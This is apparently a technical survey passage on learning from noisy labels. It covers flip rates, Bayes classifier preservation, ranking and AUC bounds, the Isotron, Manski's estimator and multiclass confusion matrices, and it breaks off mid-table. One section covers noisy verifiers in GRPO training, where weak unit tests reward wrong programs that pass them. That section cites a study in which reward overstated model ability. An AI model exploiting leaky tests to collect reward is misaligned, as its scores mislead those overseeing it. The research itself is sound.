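When x is a proof and x′ is a factual answer, the first term is +0.002 and the second is −0.315. The proof is slightly more likely to be acceptable, but it ranks far lower because the reviewer makes mistakes on proofs much more often.

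The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of ranking quality, is the probability that a random acceptable answer ranks above a random flawed one, with ties counting half. Putting D below A lowers the AUC only from 83.1% to 82.4%, because the two kinds are almost equally safe. If the reviewer's flip rate on proofs were 46%, proofs would also rank below practical advice, and the AUC would drop to 73.3%.

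Even a flip rate that follows a simple formula can make η̃ rank examples differently from η. Menon and colleagues consider ρ = η/2, which makes η̃ equal to η(3/2 − η). As η increases, η̃ rises until η reaches 0.75 and then falls, so an answer with a 95% chance of being acceptable ranks below one with a 60% chance.

**The lowest achievable error rate**, or Bayes error, is the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all inputs. It limits how much a classifier can improve. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it by averaging min(c, 1 − c) over examples, where c is the probability that the example is positive. The method needs neither the inputs nor a trained model. Random error in c biases the estimate even if the error averages to zero, but they show how to correct the bias if we know which side of one half each true probability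 is on.

In the running example we do know the side, but the correction doesn't help. Label flips shift the posterior by ρ(1 − 2η). This shift is always towards one half, so it doesn't average to zero. The corrected estimate is still 37.3%, nearly twice the true 19.5%. It is a valid upper bound under the assumptions of the one-half result. But the marks alone give no lower bound above zero, because in the world where η is always 0 or 1 the best classifier makes no mistakes. A 45% cap on the flip rate would raise the lower bound to 3.25%.

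This overestimation also happens with real data. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) studied CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 50 people labeled each of 10,000 small images. They reduced the task to telling animals from everything else. Their estimate of the lowest achievable error was above the 0.05% test error of an existing model, which would make that model better than the best possible one. They attribute this to the images having been shrunk before people labeled them, which made the task harder and the labels less certain. Having only 50 labels per image can't explain the overestimate because, as they prove, too few labels bias the estimate downwards, here by at most 0.28 percentage points.

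Ushio and colleagues correct the distorted probabilities by isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing function from those probabilities to actual labels. They prove that this recovers the lowest achievable error if the distorted probabilities rank the examples in the same order as η and each example also comes with one label drawn from the true posterior. The reviewer's marks meet neither condition.

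The second condition is also questionable in one of their applications. They used 32,829 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to estimate how often an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. For calibration they used the conference's accept and reject decisions. If those decisions are sometimes wrong, the estimate describes how predictable they are rather than how often an ideal reviewer would err.

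**Calibration** fails because the noisy posterior η̃ is calibrated only to the reviewer's approval, so recalibrating it on more of the reviewer's marks would change nothing. Averaged over the four kinds, η̃ differs from η by 0.18. A company that used the marks to choose between a model reporting η and one reporting η̃ would wrongly keep the second. The first would look badly overconfident because it would report 97% confidence in proofs that the reviewer approves only 54.7% of the time.

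## What if errors depend on the true answer?

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer is as likely to reject an acceptable answer as to approve a flawed one with the same features. A lenient reviewer is more likely to approve a flawed answer than to reject an acceptable one, and a strict reviewer is the opposite. Either kind of reviewer can give most of an input's marks to the verdict less likely to be correct, even if both flip rates are below one half.

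### The shifted threshold

Collecting the terms in η turns the general formula for the noisy posterior into

η̃ = ρ0 + (1 − ρ1 − ρ0) · η,

where every quantity may depend on x. If the two flip rates sum to less than 1, η̃ rises with η. Setting η̃ to one half and solving for η gives the clean posterior at which the majority of marks switches from 0 to 1:

η* = (1/2 − ρ0) / (1 − ρ1 − ρ0).

If the rates are equal, η* is one half, which agrees with the earlier identity. Otherwise it differs from one half by (ρ1 − ρ0) / (2(1 − ρ1 − ρ0)). Leniency lowers η* and strictness raises it, and a given gap between the rates moves η* further from one half when errors are more common.

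Suppose the reviewer now approves 40% of flawed answers and rejects 10% of acceptable ones, regardless of the type of answer. Both error rates are below one half, but η* = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Kind of answer | η | η̃ | Best verdict | Majority of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short factual answers | 0.95 | 0.875 | accept | accept |
| B: practical advice | 0.70 | 0.75 | accept | accept |
| C: replies to vague requests | 0.40 | 0.60 | reject | accept |
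| D: long technical proofs | 0.97 | 0.885 | accept | accept |

This reviewer approves most replies to vague requests, although 60% of them are flawed. A learner that predicts the reviewer's marks as well as possible therefore accepts everything and is wrong 24.5% of the time instead of 19.5%. This company minds withholding a good answer as much as releasing a flawed one, whereas a cut-off of 0.2 would suit a company that minds withholding a good answer four times as much.

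The marks rank the four kinds correctly, as D, A, B, C. Constant flip rates that sum to less than 1 preserve the order, because η̃ is then the same increasing function of η everywhere.

### Certain labels are an exception

If the input determines the clean label, η is always 0 or 1. The reviewer then approves an acceptable answer with probability 1 − ρ1 and a flawed one with probability ρ0. If both rates are below one half, the majority of marks is right, however much the rates differ. The formula for η* gives the same result. Under this condition, η* lies strictly between 0 and 1, so η = 0 falls below it and η = 1 falls above it.

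Many results on label noise assume, in some form, that the input determines the true label, so they can use the simpler condition that each flip rate is below one half. Angluin and Laird make this assumption, as do Ghosh and colleagues for flip rates that vary. Cannings and Fan mention work on noise that depends on both input and label, in which the two classes never overlap. The simpler condition is correct in these settings but fails when classes overlap, as the example of the lenient reviewer shows.

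If neither flip rate exceeds r, and r is below one half, η* lies between (1/2 − r)/(1 − r) and (1/2)/(1 − r). For r = 0.4, that is between 0.17 and 0.83. The majority is then right about factual answers and proofs, whose true labels are nearly certain, whichever way the reviewer leans. It could be wrong about practical advice or replies to vague requests, where the true label is less certain.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest treating the Bayes classifier's prediction as the correct label. This makes the correct label certain in every case but doesn't remove the difficulty. The correct label for replies to vague requests would always be "flawed". The lenient reviewer approves 60% of these replies, so the flip rate measured against this label would be 60%, which violates the condition.

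### A condition that covers every case

For overlapping classes, we need a condition that involves η as well as the flip rates. Subtracting one half from the noisy posterior gives

η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − ρ1 − ρ0)(η − 1/2) + (ρ0 − ρ1)/2.

The first term is the true signal, weakened by the errors. The second is the reviewer's lean towards approval or rejection. Cannings and Fan prove that the Bayes classifier survives if, wherever η is not one half, the flip rates sum to less than 1 and

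(ρ1 − ρ0) / ((2η − 1)(1 − ρ1 − ρ0)) < 1.

This condition holds when the difference between the two flip rates either favours the more likely true label or is too small to make the other label more likely. The left side is zero when flips don't depend on the true label. The denominator shrinks as η approaches one half, so the two flip rates must approach each other near the decision boundary. If some inputs have η arbitrarily close to one half, both above and below it, any constant nonzero difference between the rates misplaces the boundary.

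Cannings and Fan also bound the excess risk. If the flip rates sum to at most 2ρ*, with ρ* below one half, and the ratio above is never more than some a* below 1, then

excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / ((1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*)).

Suppose the reviewer approves 20% of flawed answers and rejects 10% of acceptable ones. η* is then 0.43, just above the 0.40 for replies to vague requests, and all four majority verdicts are correct. But the margin on the vague requests is so small that the factor in the bound is 5, compared with 1.43 for a reviewer who errs 15% of the time on both kinds of answer.

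### Nearest neighbours, support vector machines and linear discriminants

Even when the noise leaves the boundary intact, whether a learner finds it also depends on the learning method. Cannings and Fan study three standard methods. Two of them are k-nearest-neighbour, which takes a majority vote among the k training examples closest to the new input, and the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which fits a curved boundary of almost any shape. Both converge to the best classifier for the noisy labels (the support vector machine if the inputs are bounded), so both converge to the Bayes classifier when the condition above holds and η̃ is one half only where η is.

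Cannings and Fan's finer results assume that, near the boundary, the chance of approving a flawed answer depends only on how acceptable it looks, and the chance of rejecting an acceptable one depends in the same way on how flawed it looks. Under this assumption, the support vector machine has the same guaranteed rate of convergence as with clean labels. For nearest neighbours, they calculate exactly how much the label noise increases the excess risk in the limit of many examples. With five-dimensional inputs, well-chosen values of k and a constant flip rate of 10%, the excess risk is 1.22 times its value with clean labels.

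Some noise even helps. In one of the paper's settings, the flip rate is 10% at the boundary, and flawed answers are more likely to pass the more acceptable they look. The limiting excess risk is then 0.92 times what it would be with clean labels. Near the boundary, a reviewer who errs this way is judging by how acceptable an answer looks, so the reviewer's labels agree with the Bayes classifier more often than the true labels do. The paper's simulations gave ratios close to this prediction.

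Linear discriminant analysis usually fails even when every label has the same chance of being flipped, because it models each class as a bell-shaped cloud and the noise makes that model false. Cannings and Fan show that under such noise its straight boundary has the right direction but usually the wrong position. If one class is more common, the position is correct at only one distance between the clouds for each flip rate. In their opening example, one class makes up 10% of the data and 30% of labels are flipped. The lowest possible error is 7.0%, but their formula gives linear discriminant analysis an error of 8.6% with unlimited data. It correctly identifies only 16% of the rarer class, compared with 46% for the Bayes classifier.

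### Constant rates can be corrected, varying rates cannot

If the company knows the flip rates, it can undo the shift. Solving the formula for η gives

η = (η̃ − ρ0) / (1 − ρ1 − ρ0).

For the lenient reviewer, η is above one half when η̃ is above 0.65, and a learner that uses this cut-off rejects the replies to vague requests again. The learner also recovers η, so it can use any other threshold. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues studied learning with known, constant error rates. Later methods, known as loss correction, estimate the rates and adjust the training loss to match.

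Estimating the rates usually requires anchor points, which are inputs whose true label is certain. If the company knows that one kind of answer is always acceptable and another always flawed, the reviewer's rejection rate on the first is ρ1 and the approval rate on the second is ρ0. These two numbers apply beyond the anchor points only if the rates don't vary by input.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* proves that this gap is fundamental. Suppose the two flip rates sum to at most ρ at every input, where ρ < 1 (the abstract calls ρ the average noise rate). Then for every learning method and any number of noisy labels, some problem satisfying this condition gives an expected excess risk of at least ρ/16, even among problems with anchor points for both labels.

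The proof uses two worlds with the same marks. For ρ = 0.5, consider a kind of answer that the reviewer approves half the time. In the first world, two thirds of these answers are acceptable, and the reviewer catches every flaw but rejects a quarter of the acceptable ones. In the second, one third are acceptable, and the reviewer approves all of those and a quarter of the flawed ones. The best verdict on these answers is to accept them in the first world and reject them in the second. The wrong verdict raises the error rate on them from one third to two thirds, even though every flip rate is at most 25%.

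In the paper's construction, these answers make up three quarters of the inputs. A direct count gives an average excess risk of 12.5 points across the two worlds, so the bound of ρ/16, about 3 points, is conservative. The problem can also occur when the marks aren't tied, as in the earlier example of a 60% approval rate for mostly flawed answers.

The paper calls it optimal to choose the classifier with the fewest disagreements, but only in the sense that the upper bound for this method, like the lower bound, is proportional to ρ. With enough data, the method's risk is at most 3ρ above that of the best candidate. This bound of 3ρ is 48 times the lower bound, and it exceeds 100% when ρ is above one third.

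### Noisy verifiers in reinforcement learning

Some uses of noisy labels compare answers with one another instead of with a fixed cut-off. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several answers to a problem, an automatic verifier such as a set of unit tests marks each one 1 or 0, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. If the verifier's flip rates are constant, an answer with probability η of being correct has expected reward

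ρ0 + Jη, where J = 1 − ρ1 − ρ0.

J, known as Youden's index, is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When J is positive, a higher chance of being correct means a higher expected reward. This holds even when one flip rate exceeds one half. For example, a verifier that accepts every correct program and 70% of wrong ones has J = 0.3. Its marks would lead a classifier with a cut-off of one half to accept every program, including the wrong ones, but a correct program still earns 0.3 more on average than a wrong one.

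Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, so correct answers have an average advantage of J/σ over wrong ones. In the simplest version of their model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

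−c · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where c is a positive constant set by the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, p stays put on average, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. Within this model, noise with a positive J affects how fast training goes but not where it ends.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as the truth and flipped them at random, independently for each attempt. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. They measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt, which was about 12.8% before training.

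| Wrong programs rewarded (ρ0) | Correct programs rejected (ρ1) | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted change of direction at J = 0. A verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Part of the collapse may have occurred because failing models can produce overlong answers, which the training software scores as zero.

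The experiment gives less support to the claim that noise doesn't change the final result. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the runs would have ended.

Of the two verifiers with J = 0.3, the one that rejects correct programs also did better than the one that never does but rewards wrong programs. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their result that errors eventually vanish faster when the verifier never rejects correct programs, but that result favors the verifier that did worse. The early phase of their formula explains the difference better. When 87% of programs are wrong, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier that rejects correct programs and 0.44 for the other, so dividing by σ makes the first verifier's signal more than twice as strong.

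### When the verifier repeats the same mistake

With a real test suite, a wrong program that passes weak tests passes them every time, so ρ0 is 1 for that program and 0 for a wrong program that the tests catch. The average J can be well above zero even though the wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. If a group contains no correct program, the wrong ones that pass receive all the reinforcement.

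Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of such errors in an experiment with preregistered main analyses. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One version used the original tests, about 3 per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 other tasks, using the larger kind of test suite.

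The weak tests did little measurable harm. Models trained on the larger test suites solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the new tasks than models trained on the weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The interval excludes the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had chosen in advance as the threshold for concern. But during training, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the larger suites, so the reward overstated the models' ability.

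The errors clustered heavily by task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and, among those that passed the weak tests, recorded the share that failed the larger suite. Zhang used this to flag 77 tasks as leaky. On them, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Eighteen tasks accounted for about half of all these false positives. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every program that passed was a false positive.

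The larger suite also mislabels some correct programs. In an exploratory audit of all 2,821 false positives, Zhang confirmed only 47.6% as wrong programs, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others included correct programs that the larger suite rejected because its tests were defective.

When J is positive, Rad and colleagues' model predicts that wrong answers eventually disappear. The share of false positives among rewarded programs fell in one of the three model families that Zhang trained, but stayed flat in the other two. Zhang also found no rise in this share in 800-step runs on two families, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a small rise. Before training, the models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes instead of teaching new ones, but limits the claim to models of this size and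 training of this length.

Persistent errors can do more damage in other settings. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which the effects of systematic false positives ranged from stalled progress to collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

A more capable verifier may also make more mistakes when it judges a more capable model. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to tell false positives from correct programs by reading the code. Its AUC was about 0.90 and 0.89 on programs by the two other small models that Zhang had trained, but only 0.62 on its own programs (0.5 is chance). A second large model did no better on those programs, so the low score may be due to subtler mistakes in the programs and not to a particular difficulty in spotting its own errors.

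## What if the error rate depends only on how uncertain the true label is?

In the running example, the reviewer errs far more often on proofs than on factual answers, so the reviewer's marks rank proofs lower even though proofs are slightly safer. A reviewer who errs less often as the correct verdict becomes more certain would not cause this problem. That reviewer's marks would preserve the order of η and whether it is above or below one half, but still not its value.

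Suppose flips are label-independent and the flip rate depends on the input only through its clean posterior, so that ρ(x) = f(η(x)) for some function f with values below one half. The noisy posterior is then also a function of η alone:

η̃ = T(η), where T(p) = p + f(p)(1 − 2p).

The noise is order-preserving if T is increasing, so that a higher η always gives a higher η̃.

### Errors that peak near one half

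For example, if f(p) = 0.4(1 − |2p − 1|), the flip rate is 40% when η is one half and falls linearly to zero as η approaches 0 or 1.

| Kind of answer | η | Flip rate f(η) | η̃ = T(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: long technical proofs | 0.97 | 0.024 | 0.947 |
| A: short factual answers | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.914 |
| B: practical advice | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.604 |
| C: replies to vague requests | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.464 |

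The marks now give the true order. The identity behind the one-half result explains why:

T(p) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(p)) · (p − 1/2).

As p rises above one half, the second factor grows. The first factor is positive and doesn't shrink, because f doesn't rise, so the product grows. The same argument below one half shows that T falls as p falls. So T increases with p for any f that never rises as p moves away from one half.

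The noise shrinks some gaps between inputs and widens others. Two kinds of answer with η of 0.50 and 0.52 would have noisy posteriors only 0.005 apart, so the company would need many marks to order them correctly. But the gap between factual answers and proofs grows from 0.02 to 0.033.

### A flip rate that depends on η can still reverse the order

Suppose the reviewer never errs when η is 0.6 but errs 45% of the time when η is 0.9. The noisy posteriors are then 0.60 and 0.54. Both are on the correct side of one half, but the safer answers now rank lower. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 quadruples the distance from one half, so the correct ranking is preserved only if 1 − 2ρ, which is 1 at η = 0.6, is still above 1/4 at η = 0.9. The error rate there must therefore be below 37.5%. This means errors can become somewhat more common as η moves away from one half without reversing the ranking.

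The original reviewer's flip rates are also a function of η, since the four kinds of answer have four different values of η. This function rises from 0.10 at η = 0.95 (factual answers) to 0.45 at η = 0.97 (proofs). For proofs to remain more likely than factual answers to receive a positive noisy label, the reviewer would have to mislabel fewer than 11.7% of proofs.

Whether errors peak near one half depends on what makes an answer hard to judge. With practical advice, the answer's features may leave the correct verdict open. η is then near one half, and frequent errors there don't harm the order. But a proof may be hard to judge because the reviewer can't follow it, even though nearly all such proofs are sound. This second kind of difficulty breaks the assumption. The violation can't be detected from the marks alone, because a reviewer who never errs satisfies the assumption and could have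 produced the same marks.

### When errors also depend on the true answer

Menon and colleagues extended the idea in 2016 to flip rates that differ between true 1s and true 0s. They developed it further in a journal version, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, where they call it boundary-consistent noise. The two flip rates must sum to less than 1, with the sum bounded away from 1 across inputs, and must meet three conditions:

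1. Both flip rates depend on the input only through a score s(x), and whenever one input has a higher η than another, it also has a higher score.
2. As the score rises, neither flip rate falls until η reaches one half, and neither rises after that.
3. The difference ρ1 − ρ0 never increases with the score.

The third condition means the reviewer must not lean further towards rejection as answers get better. It holds if both rates are constant or if they are equal at every input.

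Proposition 7 of the 2016 paper establishes that such noise preserves the order of η. The original proof works through several cases, but the formula for label-dependent flips gives a shorter one:

η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − ρ1 − ρ0)(η − 1/2) + (ρ0 − ρ1)/2.

The second condition means that the factor 1 − ρ1 − ρ0 never shrinks as η moves away from one half, so the first term increases with η for the same reason as before. The third condition means that the second term never decreases as η increases, so the sum of the two terms increases with η.

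The order can reverse without the third condition. Suppose 70% of one kind of answer and 75% of another are acceptable, and the reviewer rejects 30% of the acceptable answers of each kind. The reviewer also approves 40% of the flawed answers of the first kind but none of the flawed answers of the second. Neither flip rate rises with η, so the second condition holds. But the reviewer approves 61% of the first kind and only 52.5% of the second, even though a larger share of the second kind is acceptable.

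Despite its name, boundary-consistent noise doesn't always preserve the Bayes decision boundary. For example, the lenient reviewer meets all three conditions because both flip rates are constant, but still approves most replies to vague requests. If the flips are label-independent and meet the first two conditions, the marks preserve both the boundary and the order.

### How good is a ranking learned from the marks?

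A learner with limited data only approximates the best ranking of the reviewer's marks. Call the gap between a ranking's AUC and the highest possible AUC its shortfall. Proposition 8 bounds the shortfall on clean labels in terms of the shortfall on noisy ones. Let π be the share of answers that are acceptable, π̃ the share that the reviewer approves, and 2ρmax the largest value of ρ1 + ρ0. Then

clean shortfall ≤ [π̃(1 − π̃) / (π(1 − π))] · noisy shortfall / (1 − 2ρmax).

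A ranking loses AUC when it puts two inputs in the wrong order, and the loss is proportional to the difference in their posteriors. Boundary-consistent noise never reverses that difference and never shrinks it below 1 − 2ρmax times its original size. The first fraction in the bound appears because AUC compares acceptable answers with flawed ones, and their proportions differ between the true labels and the marks.

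If the kinds are equally common and have the flip rates in the table above, the bound limits the clean shortfall to about 2.9 times the noisy one. A ranking whose only mistake was putting replies to vague requests above practical advice would lose 4.5 points of AUC on the marks and 10.1 on clean labels, a ratio of about 2.3.

The 2018 version shows that a similar bound holds for any order-preserving noise that shrinks differences in η by no more than a fixed factor. The three conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

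In 2018, Menon and colleagues also illustrated the bounds with a simulation. They used 16 inputs, with η equal to 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1. The flip rate was 49% at the eighth input and a constant rate between 10% and 40% at all the others. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,600 labels, the excess risk and the AUC shortfall both fell towards zero, and the excess risk fell faster at lower constant rates. The simulation in effect tested only constant flip rates, because η is one half at the eighth input, where both labels are equally likely and flipping them at any rate leaves their distribution unchanged. Menon and colleagues nevertheless took the results as evidence that a few inputs with very noisy labels do little harm.

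### Why the levels stay unknown

If the company knew T, it could invert T to recover η from the noisy posterior. But even if the company knows that errors peak near one half, the marks don't determine T, because an error-free reviewer, for whom T(p) = p, could have produced the same marks.

Knowing the order doesn't rule out much higher levels either. The four noisy posteriors in the table are also compatible with η = 0.99 for practical advice, 0.995 for factual answers and 0.999 for proofs. The flip rates would then be about 39%, 8% and 5%. They fall as η rises, as the assumption requires.

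Menon and colleagues, crediting an observation by Du and Cai (2015), give an example that covers a whole dataset. Suppose the clean label is 1 when a score z is positive and 0 when it is negative. Let each label flip with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|), which is almost one half when z is near zero and falls as z moves away. The noisy label is then 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is the logistic regression formula. A learner therefore can't tell these labels from error-free labels whose true probabilities follow that formula.

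The company can still use the order to choose the riskiest answers for a second opinion. If it wants to release answers only when η exceeds 0.9, it needs one unknown number, T(0.9), instead of a flip rate for every input. For the reviewer in the table, T(0.9) is 0.836. The company could estimate this number from a sample of clean labels.

### Learning the order with the Isotron

Noise usually changes the curve that turns a score into a probability, so a learner that assumes a particular curve may fit the noisy labels badly. *The Isotron Algorithm* (Kalai and Sastry, 2009) introduced a method that learns the curve along with the score. It combines the perceptron, an early algorithm for learning a linear classifier, with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function to data.

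The Isotron assumes a single-index model. Each input is a list of numerical features, a weighted sum of the features gives a score, and an unknown non-decreasing function, or link function, turns the score into a probability. Starting with all weights at zero and a fixed initial link, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. For each example, it subtracts the predicted probability from the observed label and multiplies each feature by the difference. It averages the results over all examples and adds them to the weights. This raises the scores of inputs similar to those whose predictions were too low.
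2. It sorts the examples by their new scores and fits the non-decreasing function closest to the labels in squared error, averaging neighbours that are out of order. For example, if the labels sorted by score are 0, 1, 0, 1, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.

Menon and colleagues proved that the Isotron can learn from labels with boundary-consistent noise. If the clean posterior follows a single-index model and the flip rates depend on the same score, the noisy posterior follows a single-index model with the same weights but a different link. The Isotron can fit this model because it assumes only that the link never decreases and has a bounded slope. For a variant that limits the slope of the fitted link, they showed that the AUC shortfall on clean labels goes to zero as the amount of noisy data grows. If the flips are also label-independent, so does the excess risk of the classifier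 that thresholds the estimate at one half.

The algorithm estimates η̃ rather than η. Menon and colleagues note that the flip rates can be worked out from η̃ if they do not depend on the label and the clean link is known exactly, for example because the input determines the label with a known margin. Without such knowledge, the Isotron cannot separate the clean link from the noise.

### Experiments with the Isotron

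Menon and colleagues reported in 2016 that the Isotron reached 99.46% accuracy on synthetic points whose labels were nearly random close to a straight line. In 2018 they ran a similar test in which the clean labels near the line were also uncertain. After 1,000 rounds on 5,000 noisy examples, the estimated curve closely matched the true noisy posterior.

They also tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using zeros and nines from the USPS dataset and sixes and sevens from MNIST. They flipped training labels at random and trained three linear models, one with the method, one with ridge regression (a form of least squares) and one with logistic regression. They then measured each model's accuracy on test images with clean labels. The table gives the 2018 results, averaged over 25 sets of random flips. The noise setting controls the highest flip rate.

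| Noise setting | USPS: ridge | USPS: logistic | USPS: Isotron | MNIST: ridge | MNIST: logistic | MNIST: Isotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.77% | 100.00% | 99.77% | 99.47% | 99.71% | 99.51% |
| 0.1 | 99.35% | 95.25% | 99.23% | 99.18% | 99.24% | 99.49% |
| 0.2 | 97.52% | 92.60% | 98.87% | 98.83% | 98.87% | 99.45% |
| 0.3 | 92.32% | 87.56% | 97.30% | 98.09% | 98.04% | 99.45% |
| 0.4 | 82.44% | 79.63% | 89.18% | 96.78% | 96.57% | 99.41% |
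| 0.5 | 71.10% | 70.09% | 72.35% | 93.90% | 93.56% | 99.25% |

On MNIST, the Isotron lost only about a quarter of a point between the cleanest and noisiest settings, while the other two models lost about six. On USPS, it had a clear advantage at intermediate noise levels, but at the highest level its lead over ridge regression was within the statistical uncertainty. The Isotron probably did better because the other two models assume a fixed link.

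Whether the results confirm the theory of boundary-consistent noise is less certain. Menon and colleagues say they made errors most common near the boundary, but the formula in the 2018 paper makes errors more common farther from it. Either the formula is a misprint or the experiment tested a different kind of noise.

Menon and colleagues also compared the same three methods on 12 standard datasets without adding noise to the labels. The Isotron had the highest average accuracy on nine. They take this as a sign that boundary-consistent noise describes real labelling to some extent. This is weak evidence, because a flexible link can help even when every label is correct, and several of the differences were smaller than the standard errors.

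### Manski's maximum score estimator

Economists who study choices face a similar distinction between side and order. Suppose a person chooses between two options, and v(x) is the typical difference in value between the first and the second, given the observed features x. The person takes the first option when v(x) + e is positive, where e is an unobserved shock.

In papers from 1975 and 1985, Charles Manski assumed only that the median of e is zero for every x. The shock is then as likely to favour one option as the other, so people choose the first option more than half the time exactly when v(x) is positive. His maximum score estimator treats v(x) as a weighted sum of the features and selects the weights for which the sign of that sum correctly predicts the most observed choices. In label-noise terms, the clean label is the option with the higher typical value, and the flip rate is the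 probability that the shock reverses the choice. The observed choices are the noisy labels, and the estimator minimises 0-1 loss on them.

The spread of the shock can vary with x, so a more strongly favoured option may be chosen less often. With normally distributed shocks, the first option is chosen 84% of the time if its advantage is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, but only 60% of the time if its advantage is 2 and the standard deviation is 8. If v can be any function, the zero-median assumption therefore determines only which option is favoured.

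Manski's estimator can recover more because it relies on v being linear. If the features vary enough, the boundary where v is zero determines the weights up to a positive multiple, and therefore how v ranks the examples. That ranking can be wrong if v is curved, even if the estimated boundary is right.

A single-index model instead assumes that the shock has the same distribution for every x. The probability of choosing the first option is then F(v(x)) for some unknown non-decreasing function F. If F is strictly increasing, we can recover the order of v from the choice frequencies, whatever the shape of F. Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, for comparisons of AI responses with an unknown link, that an increasing transformation of the index leaves the model unchanged. A difference of 2 in the index therefore need not mean twice the advantage of a difference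 of 1 unless further assumptions fix the scale.

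## When does the most likely answer survive with more than two options?

With two verdicts, every mistake turns one into the other. With three or more, it also matters which wrong verdict the reviewer gives.

Suppose the company asks its reviewer to mark each answer as acceptable (class 1), incomplete (class 2) or wrong (class 3). The clean posterior at an input x is now a list of three probabilities, η1(x), η2(x) and η3(x), which sum to 1. The Bayes classifier picks the class with the largest probability, the top answer. With K classes, the reviewer's error rates at x form a K × K table called a confusion matrix. Its entry Eij(x) is the probability that the reviewer marks j when the true label is i. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct mark. Adding up the ways in which a mark of j can arise gives

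η̃j(x) = η1(x) · E1j(x) + … + ηK(x) · EKj(x).

For two classes, this is the earlier formula with flip rates ρ1 and ρ0.

### Why "wrong less than half the time" is the wrong test

A reviewer can be wrong more than half the time without changing the most likely verdict. Suppose an answer is certainly wrong, and the reviewer gives it the right verdict 40% of the time and each of the other two verdicts 30% of the time. The noisy posterior is (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), so the right verdict is still the most likely. When the clean label is certain, the noisy posterior is that label's row of the confusion matrix, so the most likely label stays the same exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest in the row, as Zhu and colleagues prove. With ten classes, a reviewer who is right 11% of the time still leaves the most likely label unchanged if each wrong label gets about 9.9%.

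A reviewer can also be right most of the time and still change the top answer. Suppose 45% of answers with certain features are acceptable, 40% are incomplete and 15% are wrong. The reviewer mistakes 20% of the acceptable answers for incomplete ones and makes no other errors. The noisy posterior is then

acceptable: 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36

incomplete: 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.49

wrong: 0.15

Only 9% of the marks are wrong, but a learner trained on unlimited marks would still classify these answers as incomplete. The most likely mark changes once markers mistake more than 5.6% of acceptable answers for incomplete ones.

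With two classes, we could rule out such failures by requiring the same error rate, below one half, for both true labels. That isn't enough with three. Suppose the reviewer mislabels 20% of each class, and the errors always mark acceptable answers as incomplete, incomplete ones as wrong and wrong ones as acceptable. The noisy posterior is (0.39, 0.41, 0.20), so "incomplete" is again the most likely label.

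### Errors spread evenly over the wrong classes

Now suppose the reviewer errs at a rate ρ(x) that doesn't depend on the true label, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels is equally likely. A mark of k arises either from a true k marked correctly or from one of the other classes marked as k, so

η̃k = (1 − ρ)ηk + (ρ/(K − 1)) · (1 − ηk) = (1 − Kρ/(K − 1)) · ηk + ρ/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every class. Subtracting the formula for class j from the formula for class i therefore removes it:

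η̃i − η̃j = (1 − Kρ/(K − 1)) · (ηi − ηj).

The factor is positive as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K, which is two thirds for three classes and 90% for ten. For two classes, the factor is 1 − 2ρ. The reviewer in effect picks a label at random from all K classes for a share Kρ/(K − 1) of the answers and marks the rest correctly. Such noise preserves the order of all the classes by probability at each input, but it hides the probabilities themselves. We would need those to choose a set of labels that contains the true one 90% of the time.

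Zhu and colleagues tested this limit by replacing training labels with wrong ones chosen uniformly at random. They trained a small neural network on MNIST and a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The linear classifier used features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels.

| Share of labels made wrong | 0% | 50% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
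|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
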